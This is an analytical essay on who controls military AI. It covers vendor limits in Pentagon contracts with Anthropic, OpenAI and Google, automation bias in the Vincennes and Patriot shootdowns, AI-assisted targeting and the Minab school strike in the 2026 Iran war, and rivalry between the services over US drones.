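OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": the company's technology would not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions about people. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", but it prohibits OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

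That clause is narrower than the red line, because US policy does not require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model, which runs only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also work alongside the government. A cloud model can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link, but it could still rank targets or assign drones while the link works, so the company's filters and engineers would have to catch such uses. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof of its protections, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* doubted that the contract prevented domestic surveillance. On March 2, OpenAI published added wording that rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data.

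Google kept less control over its models. In April it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees had urged it to refuse, The Next Web reported. Under the contract, the Pentagon is not supposed to use Gemini for mass surveillance at home, or to run autonomous weapons or pick their targets, unless people keep "appropriate" oversight and control. But according to Tom's Hardware, Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help change its safety settings when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who criticized the terms as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". After an internal ethics review, Google did use another kind of control by leaving a $100 million Pentagon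 contest to develop drone swarms.

By May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026). A company's power to set limits seems to depend heavily on how easily the military can replace it. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because others were willing to sign, and its AI chief said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. Yet Anthropic kept some influence. In April, while the designation was in force, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a more capable model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it.

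### Who should set the limits?

One argument for letting vendors set limits is that they know their systems well. Anthropic trained Claude and has studied how it fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons is evidence that a buyer should want. A supplier that refuses in public also alerts legislators and voters to a practice they might not otherwise hear about, which makes it one of the outside alarms in Feaver's account of how civilians monitor officers. Anthropic stated its limits openly before the sale. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) distinguished them from operational decisions, which the company said belong to the military. A truck manufacturer can similarly set a maximum load without commanding the convoy.

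The opposing argument is that nobody elected Anthropic. Thayer, who also filed a court brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court shared this concern and warned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). People who like Anthropic's limits might also object to another company's. For example, a supplier with large sales in China might forbid the use of its software in a war over Taiwan, and it would have the same right to do so.

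These arguments apply differently to the two limits. Whether Claude can reliably tell a bus from a launcher is a technical question. Anthropic's evidence deserves weight, but the Pentagon can run its own tests. Whether the government may assemble purchased data into files on its citizens is a political question, and a company has no special authority to answer it. Elected government also includes Congress, which had passed no law on either limit when Hegseth set the deadline. In February, the executive branch alone was deciding what "lawful" use would mean in practice. An elected government could reasonably reject a vendor's terms and buy elsewhere. Punishing the vendor's unrelated business is much harder to defend, and Lin called this part of the campaign a secondary boycott.

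The episode gives only limited support to the idea that control is moving to companies. Anthropic influenced Claude's behavior through training before delivery, but afterward the company could not see or stop a prohibited use. It lost the customer when it insisted on its terms.

### When everyone has a part and nobody answers

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Software adds to the number of people involved. In a hypothetical case, a drone destroys a bus after its software identifies it as a launcher with 85 percent confidence. The general had set the threshold at 90 percent, but a sergeant had lowered it to 80 because the unit was missing real launchers. The engineers had never tested the software in rain, and the company's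 latest version scored long vehicles higher than the previous version did. Each of them can truthfully say that the attack would not have happened without somebody else's choice.

An investigation could still blame the sergeant, but that would not show that anyone had been in control. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The stricter test is whether the same person, or at least people who talk to one another, knew about a choice, could have changed it and must answer for it. If the company has the knowledge, the general has the authority and the sergeant gets the blame, there is very little oversight, even though many people are involved. The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic already had a similar division. Anthropic understood the model but could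 not see how the military used it, while the military could see the uses but was operating what Michael called a "black box".

A force that has moved control to other people can look much like one that has lost it, because operators in both approve strikes quickly and seldom refuse. An inspector would need evidence other than the operators' decisions to tell the two apart.

| What to examine | If control has moved | If control has weakened |
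|---|---|---|
| Time and staff | Reviews before use get longer as reviews at the strike get shorter | Reviews get shorter at every stage |
| Refusals | Testers hold back versions and planners narrow missions | Almost nobody refuses anything, at any stage |
| Changes by units | Commanders and engineers learn of them and can reverse them | Nobody keeps track of which settings are in use |
| After a mistaken strike | Investigators trace it to a choice, and the person responsible corrects it for every unit | Each group blames another, or only the operator pays |

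The US evidence on the first row is mixed. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies ran security tests and evaluations on each new version of Claude before the military could use it, without Anthropic's supervision. This gave people other than the operator real control. But the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office and Hegseth's memo are evidence against such a shift. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and that only three of ten authorized responsible-AI jobs were filled by February 2026, as Bot Mutiny also reported. Evaluators elsewhere may still be doing the work of the empty posts. A better measure would be how often those evaluators have rejected a version, and whether the military then waited for a better one.

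## Can operators and commanders still refuse the machine? Evidence from air defense and targeting

Testers can reject software before a unit receives it. Once it is in use, only operators and commanders can refuse its proposals, and the three forecasts differ on whether they will still be able to. Refusal requires doctrine that permits it, training that gives people some idea of when to doubt the machine, and a headquarters with enough staff to check its proposals. Air defense has the longest record of evidence, because crews have used highly automated systems to fire at aircraft since the 1980s.

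### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, late in the Iran-Iraq War, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield with both civilian and military traffic. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays them to the crew and guides missiles toward them. Aegis also records its data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could compare the crew's reports with the ship's tapes.

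| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending toward the ship | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet |
| Speed | Accelerating, as an attacker might | About 380 knots, ordinary for a climbing airliner |
| Identification signal | A military code that the crew linked to Iran's F-14 fighters | A code that civilian aircraft use |

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Captain Will Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The sailor who read the military code had probably left the receiver aimed at the airfield, where it picked up a different aircraft. After someone announced an F-14, others in the control room began to see one. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. One officer called out that the contact might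 be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the warning, but he was also directing a gunfight. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

The crew kept full control of the weapon and, in effect, overruled the machine without knowing it. Anyone who wants software to make more of these decisions can fairly cite this case. O'Connor recalled in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that later inquiries, including one by Newsweek, also blamed overwhelmed people on the ship.

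Still, the correct data were hard to use. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to work it out by comparing successive altitudes on a small display. Fisher and Kingma, in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (2001), also note that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and given the old number to a distant aircraft. A sailor who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. The investigators recommended better displays, and the Navy began a long research program on decisions under stress.

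Commander David Carlson, whose frigate *Sides* was nearby but not in the gunfight, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He had similar equipment for tracking it and less to distract him. The difference suggests that how well a person uses a machine's data depends heavily on what else that person is doing.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main long-range air-defense missile, produced the opposite mistake fifteen years later. Its software classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode a person has to order each launch, while in automatic mode Patriot fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless someone stops it.

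On March 23, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew believed they were its target. In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported that several protections had failed at once. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power, and the battery lacked the codes for a second means of identification. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through another battery. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also broad enough to fit many such weapons from around the world, and should have been narrower given the weapons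 Iraq had.

The crew had about a minute to decide and the authority to hold fire. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their drills used generic threats and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The crew did more or less what their instructors had taught them, so this was not practical drift.

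After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a crew would have to act between classification and launch. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). On April 2 a Patriot unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently as a precaution. The system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The officers had a procedure for refusing a launch, but did not understand that readying the launchers would remove it.

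A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in January 2005. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, all successfully, which makes 11 engagements with the two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. The two figures give very different impressions of the same system:

- wrong engagements per friendly sortie: 2 ÷ 41,000, or about one in 20,000;
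- wrong engagements as a share of all engagements: 2 ÷ 11, or about 18 percent.

A crew could therefore watch friendly aircraft pass safely for weeks and reasonably conclude that the software hardly ever made mistakes. But when it reported a threat, there was nearly a one-in-five chance that it was wrong. Friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles that even a tiny error rate produced a large share of false alarms. An operator needs to know how often the alarms are false, but can learn from experience only how rarely the software errs overall.

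### Automate the task, then cut the training

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades and helped the Army study the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (CNAS, 2017), he traces them to two leadership decisions that each seemed sensible at the time.

The Army automated most of the work of a Patriot engagement. Ballistic missiles arrive so fast that crews need the help, and Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, which later analysts doubted, encouraged the Army to trust the automatic mode. The crew's job changed from finding and engaging targets to supervising software that did so.

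Because the new job seemed to consist of watching a screen, the Army then cut training and put less experienced people at the consoles. Hawley thinks the job required more training and experience than before. A supervisor has to understand both the air battle and the software's weaknesses, and has to recognize the rare case where the software is wrong, usually after hours of nothing happening. People mostly learn this by doing the task themselves, which automation had made unnecessary. Patriot crews rehearsed fixed drills instead. Operational tests before the war had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews to expect it.

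The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more awareness of engagements and more control over them. The Army revised the software and the procedures for using it, improved communications between batteries and headquarters, and added advanced courses for selected officers and sergeants. In 2017, Hawley still worried that the Army found it easier to change equipment than to change how it trained and assigned crews. His account fits adoption-capacity theory fairly well. The Army paid for the technology and expected it to reduce the organizational burden, but supervising automation increased that burden.

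Hawley's explanation doesn't fully account for the shootdowns. The Tornado's faulty transponder and the missing radio equipment would have endangered the aircraft whoever was at the console. Even a veteran crew might have fired with one minute to decide and their own lives apparently at risk. His argument is strongest for the second shootdown, where better knowledge of the automatic mode would have been enough to prevent the launch.

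### Experiments on advice from machines

Accidents cannot show how often people accept bad advice, because nobody investigates the cases in which they reject it. Psychologists have measured this in experiments, starting with students in simulated cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had only gauges, which were always accurate, with students who also had an automated aid that announced events. Students with the aid caught 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges caught 97 percent of the same events.

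An error of omission is missing something because no alarm sounded, and an error of commission is following a wrong recommendation. Most later work on national security has measured errors of commission.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), the largest such study, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants did the aircraft-identification task that West Point cadets later repeated. Some received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, while others received none, to show how often people change their answers without advice.

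Horowitz and Kahn also asked what participants knew about AI and how much they had used it. People with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency leveled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer worse at supervising it, though the study did not assign participants their level of experience, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. Harder images and lower confidence in their own answers also made participants more likely to switch.

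The data are from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the participants were ordinary adults, so the results are now best read as a baseline. Kahn and colleagues used them to compare young civilians with the cadets, who followed wrong AI advice about half as often.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports less encouraging results. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Few participants had relevant expertise, and the images disappeared before they could check, so they had little except the robot's response to go on.

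Language models add a further difficulty because they can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In the best direct test of this, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a model. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the doctors whose advice was sound. The doctors could ignore the model, had time to think and knew that such models make mistakes.

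A targeting officer may catch more errors than a doctor, perhaps because colleagues also check the file, or fewer, perhaps because the officer is exhausted and has 40 more files to read. None of these experiments lasted months, which is how long people take to learn to trust a machine that is nearly always right. The experiments do show that people who are formally free to refuse the machine still miss many errors, even with some training.

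### Targeting in the war with Iran

Air-defense crews have minutes to decide because something is flying toward them. Staff who choose targets for air strikes usually have longer, but a large number of targets can use up that time too.

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said afterward that algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify them, which Airwars describes as the first public acknowledgement that US forces had used AI to find targets for individual strikes. In the war with Iran, US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to Steckler.

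The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated attack options, including the direction of approach and the munitions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people always made the final decisions, while AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

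The daily figures Steckler cites from an intelligence official, which rise from under 100 to 1,000 and then 5,000, are for targets processed rather than strikes. Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days is about 342 a day, less than 7 percent of 5,000.

If Maven really ran at that rate throughout, something removed the other 93 percent. Officers may have rejected thousands of targets a day, which would be strong evidence that people can still refuse. Software may instead have ranked most of the targets so low that nobody looked at them, or "processed" may mean only that the software had sorted an image. These possibilities have opposite implications for human control, and the official's figures do not show which is correct.

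### How long could anyone look?

The review time such rates allow is simple to calculate, given an assumption about staffing:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing per day ÷ targets per day.

Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven with a cell of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war and found their output similar. Using that smaller figure, suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each spend ten hours a day only checking targets, and that one person checks each target. The table also shows the result for 200 reviewers, and for a single approving post that officers staff around the clock in shifts. None of these is a known staffing level for the war with Iran.

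| Targets per day | 20 reviewers | 200 reviewers | One approving post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 20 hours | 14 minutes |
| 342 (average strikes) | 35 minutes | 5.8 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes | 17 seconds |

If an analyst and a lawyer each have to read every file, the times in the first two columns fall by half. With a staff of 2,000, as in 2003, even 5,000 targets a day would leave four hours for each target. Reviews get shorter when leaders use the software to cut staff or lengthen the target list, not because the software requires it. Leaders could use some of the gain to check targets more carefully.

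The averages leave out preparation. A force builds much of its opening target list before a war, sometimes over years, so the 1,000 strikes of the first day do not mean that anyone had only 12 minutes per target. Reviewers can also spend seconds on a missile launcher in open desert so that they have an hour for a building in a town. Even so, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small". In 17 seconds, the approving officer could read the target's name and perhaps a summary, and would have to trust the work of everyone earlier in the process.

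### The school at Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

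The school building had once belonged to the military base next door. Some time between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off, removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt, according to Just Security. The school had been on the internet for years, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used those records to create the coordinates for the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11, citing people who knew the preliminary findings.

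An intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Staff kept revalidating the site as a military target afterward, according to a letter to Hegseth that Senator Tim Kaine's office released. Shortly before the war, officials also bypassed repeated, more general warnings that old intelligence needed to be verified again, three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

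Several inquiries followed, and their findings have reached the public mostly through unnamed officials. Central Command received an independent investigation from outside the command in April. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. CNN also reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a Crust News summary of a Bloomberg story, reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the Pentagon would hold its report until after the midterm elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released it on November 26.

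The UN mission published a report in which it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Crust News, the mission thought the building was clearly recognizable as a school and judged the outdated record to be worse than simple carelessness. The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

### Did AI play a part?

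The first officials to discuss the Iran school strike thought human error was a more likely explanation than AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that, according to former military officials who spoke to Semafor, people had given Maven outdated data. Reviewers who did not compare new satellite images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

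By September the account had changed somewhat. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, reported that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the details, but its title goes further than the evidence. AI was one of several causes, and the fault lay in how people relied on it.

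| Possible role for AI | Public evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software identified the school as a new military target | None. The site was in military records long before the war |
| Claude proposed or ranked this target | Claude was part of Maven, but nothing public connects it to this strike |
| Software helped staff finalize targets so quickly that checks suffered | Officials describe work of hours reduced to minutes, under an order for a large assault given only days earlier |
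| Staff expected software to catch old or contradictory data | Officials say that some people at Central Command expected this of Maven |

The last row describes an error of omission, like that of the students who missed what their gauges showed because the aid was silent. The experiments with cadets and aircraft images could not measure this kind of error. People could rely on Maven too much, even when it made no wrong recommendation, if they believed it was checking something it was not.

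Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people missed. Such a tool might have caught the error at Minab if it also had access to the database containing the analyst's note. This supports the view that engineers can provide control that a hurried officer cannot. But the tool also gives staff more reason to assume that the software is checking, so they may find it even harder to notice an error it misses.

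There were also fewer people left to object. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after taking office, WYSU (2026) reported. Central Command's own civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A reviewer with a recent photograph and a reason to look at it could have stopped the attack without needing to outthink an AI.

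Commanders could have refused the target, and nobody has reported that a machine stopped them from doing so. They lacked a reason to refuse, because the analyst's doubt never reached them and the reported warnings about old data did not change the list. More time for the final approval would have helped only if somebody had used it to get a new image. The bad record was older than the fast campaign and the reliance on Maven that pessimists can point to, and a slower staff with the same file might have made the same mistake. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

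Military Times reported that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The unreleased findings presumably bear on the answer. Until the Pentagon publishes them, outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind officials' phrase "overreliance on AI." The phrase could refer to one officer's habit or to a rule for the whole headquarters.

### Override rates and error rates

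Publishing the right figures could settle much of this disagreement. The override rate, the share of a machine's recommendations that people reject, is weak evidence by itself, because a low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that officers have stopped checking its recommendations.

Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each rejects 50. The figures are invented.

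| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 3 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 10 | 47 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 80% | 6% |
| Mistakes among the 950 approved | 10 | 47 |

Officers at headquarters A are exercising judgment, while those at headquarters B might as well be rejecting files at random. An observer can distinguish them only by the share of wrong recommendations each group catches, which requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

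Investigators can learn this after a strike if they assess the damage and look into reports of civilian deaths. Lewis considers such checks more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision. But they come too late for the victims and don't cover targets that officers rejected. Exercises with planted errors would fill that gap. Airport security managers insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them, and an exercise could similarly include a school with an outdated military label. The test should include cases in which the software gives no warning, because most experiments leave these out and the software seems to have given none at Minab.

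Officers need the results as much as Congress does. Hurst argues in the Modern War Institute collection that operators have to know roughly how accurate an algorithm is in different situations to avoid "abdicating judgment" where it tends to fail. Patriot crews in 2003 did not know that their alarms would be wrong almost one time in five.

Secrecy is a weak objection to publishing rates of this kind, because they need not identify any target or method. A very poor result might encourage an enemy to plant decoys, but the Pentagon could then give the figures to congressional committees in private. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) urge legislators to question defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. Legislators could also ask what share of planted errors Central Command's staff catch when they review 100 targets a day, and what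 share they catch at 1,000. If the share is about as high at 1,000, people can still refuse the machine at the speed of the war with Iran, but if it is far lower, approvals at that speed are mostly a formality.

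## Does rivalry between the services slow autonomy or speed it? Evidence from US drones since the 1990s

Members of Congress are more likely to ask how many errors a headquarters catches if someone inside the armed forces wants them to know. If Cote's argument about Polaris carries over to AI, a rival service has a reason to tell them. But competing services may also rush, and hide the faults in their own systems. The United States has more than thirty years of evidence on this from drones. People flew nearly all of these drones by remote control, so the evidence is more useful for understanding who gains control of a new weapon than for understanding weapons that choose their own targets.

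### Who would own the Predator

The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven drone that can circle for about a day and send back live video. The CIA, which is outside the armed services, did a lot to get it built. In 1993 its new director, James Woolsey, held a meeting on how to watch the fighting in Bosnia from the air, according to the CIA's *Intel Officers Bookshelf*, which summarizes Richard Whittle's history of the aircraft. The agency bought a small drone called the Gnat 750. The Pentagon then ordered a larger version, the Predator, from the same manufacturer and sent it to the Balkans in 1995.

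Crews from several services flew those early missions, and the Army had a good claim to the aircraft. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, formed a Predator squadron in 1995, before the Pentagon had decided which service would operate the aircraft. In 1996 the Secretary of Defense chose the Air Force.

DeVore (2020), in *Reluctant innovators?*, argues that the Air Force, which is run by pilots, and naval aviation never chose on their own to put drones ahead of crewed aircraft. Politicians lacked the expertise to judge what the technology could do, so they could not force them to. They did so because of competition from the Army, the CIA and the Navy's surface fleet, which had used drones to spot for its battleships' guns. DeVore thinks civilian agencies can adopt some technologies faster than the armed services because they have fewer layers of management. DeVore's argument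 extends Cote's, in which the rivals were all armed services, and contradicts Posen's, in which civilian leaders supply the pressure.

### Who takes the shot?

During the Kosovo war in 1999, a Predator drone's crew could watch an enemy vehicle but had to guide a fighter pilot to it, which often took too long. General John Jumper, who commanded US air forces in Europe, later took over the Air Force's combat command and pushed to arm the drone. A test crew fired the first missile from a flying Predator in February 2001.

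An Air Force general therefore made the decision without a rival forcing him to. It became urgent because of what the CIA had seen in the fall of 2000, when it flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan and spotted a man analysts believed was Osama bin Laden but could not strike him.

Neither organization was then eager to use the armed version. The CIA and the Pentagon argued over who would pay for it and who would fire. According to the 9/11 Commission, CIA director George Tenet asked, "What is the chain of command? Who takes the shot?" Two of his senior officials said they would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled, and told them that neither they nor he had the authority. Because a second organization was involved, officials had to discuss responsibility before anyone had used the weapon. They were still discussing it a week before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The President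 settled the matter within days of the attacks.

Competition over who should build a weapon can give civilians a choice, but when the competitors operate it together, it can be unclear who is in charge. This happened on October 7, 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, when an Air Force crew on the CIA's grounds in Virginia flew a Predator over a compound where the Taliban's leader was thought to be. Central Command, in Florida, could order the crew to fire, while two Air Force generals in Saudi Arabia were running the rest of the air campaign. According to Chris Woods's 2015 account in *The Atlantic*, the generals saw a truck explode on their screens and did not know who had ordered the strike. The Taliban leader escaped, and officials have disagreed ever since about who was to blame.

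### Gates and the Air Force

In 2007 the Air Force asked to manage the purchase of all medium- and high-altitude drones. The other services objected. The Army was developing a drone related to the Predator, later called the Gray Eagle, and did not want to depend on the Air Force for video of its own battles. Gordon England, the deputy secretary of defense, refused the request and set up a joint task force. The Air Force would have been an early version of the single owner that the Pentagon wants today, but opposition from the other services defeated the proposal.

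Robert Gates, who became Secretary of Defense in December 2006, wanted more drones over Iraq and Afghanistan immediately. In a speech at an Air Force base in April 2008, he said that getting them had been "like pulling teeth". He formed a task force to get around the delays, and in June he removed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff.

Grant writes that exasperated civilians fired the two leaders, which changed how the services adopted drones. But Gates's official reason was that an Air Force crew had unknowingly flown six nuclear-armed missiles across the country, and an inquiry had found wider neglect. The quarrel over drones probably made Gates less patient, but nobody can say how much it contributed to the firings.

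After the firings the Air Force expanded its fleet quickly, so DeVore seems to underrate civilian pressure, at least in wartime. But Gates could also point to a rival service, the Army, which in 2006 had formed its own unit of drones and light aircraft to hunt people planting bombs in Iraq. That made it harder for the Air Force to argue that the job had to wait.

The expansion weakened supervision. By 2011 the Air Force was keeping 50 patrols in the air around the clock, and for years it was short of crews and of instructors to train new ones. It repeated part of the Patriot mistake, in a milder form, by adding machines faster than it could train people to understand them.

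### Pilots with sticks, soldiers with keyboards

The Gray Eagle and the Predator came from the same company and a common design, yet the two services ran them very differently.

| | Air Force Predator and Reaper | Army Gray Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Who flies it | Officers, at first all qualified to fly crewed aircraft | Enlisted soldiers |
| How | A stick and pedals, with a view from a camera in the nose | Mouse and keyboard commands to an autopilot |
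| Landing | By hand until the late 2010s | Automatic |
| Where the crew sits | Mostly at bases in the United States | Mostly near the ground unit it supports |

The services chose these arrangements for reasons that had little to do with the technology. Air Force officers thought of an aircraft as something a pilot commands. The Army thought of a drone as equipment belonging to a ground unit, and its enlisted soldiers already operated smaller ones. The Army could also hardly have spared enough trained pilots for the job.

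Landing a drone by camera is difficult because the pilot has a narrow view and cannot feel the aircraft move. In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, complained that the Air Force had lost about a third of its Predators, many through landing errors, and asked why it did not use an automatic system. Air Force officers argued that only a trained pilot could safely land such an aircraft, but Army soldiers who were not trained pilots were doing so from keyboards. The comparison was rough, since the Predator was an older design and had flown far more hours in combat, but it was still evidence against the officers' claim.

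The Air Force accepted extensive automation in the Global Hawk, a large, high-flying surveillance drone, which complicates the usual story that Air Force pilots resisted automation. The aircraft takes off and lands by itself, and its crew directs it with a mouse and keyboard, but the Air Force still assigned qualified pilots to operate it. The service's identity had more influence on who operated the drone than on how much the computer did. The Air Force later relaxed this practice too. In 2010 it opened a career for drone pilots who had never flown anything else, and in 2016 it began training enlisted airmen to fly the Global Hawk, largely because it was short of officers.

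A person aimed and fired the weapons in both services, whether or not the aircraft landed itself. Automating the flying may even help oversight, since a crew that is less busy flying can pay more attention to the people on the ground. Another merit of the Air Force's rule was that it put a commissioned officer in command of every armed flight.

The investigation of a US attack in February 2010 gives some evidence that one service can be a useful critic of another. Helicopters in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, attacked a convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians after an Air Force Predator crew in Nevada had described it as hostile. The investigator, Major General Timothy McHale of the Army, called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional, and found that they had played down signs of children in the vehicles. An Air Force investigator might have been gentler. But McHale also criticized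 the command posts on the ground, which suggests that conscientiousness shaped his findings as much as loyalty to the Army did.

### The Navy's bomber that became a tanker

In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone, landed itself on the carrier *George H.W. Bush*. An operator gave it instructions and watched but did not steer it. Two years later it refueled in flight. Carrier landings are among the hardest tasks in aviation, so the X-47B seemed to clear the way for a combat drone.

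Officials then argued for years over what its successor should do. Some in Congress wanted a stealthy bomber, while much of the Navy wanted a cheaper surveillance aircraft. In 2016 the Navy settled on a tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray, which will refuel crewed fighters. Horowitz pointed out at a Hoover Institution event in March 2025 that the Navy had never had an established program for an armed drone.

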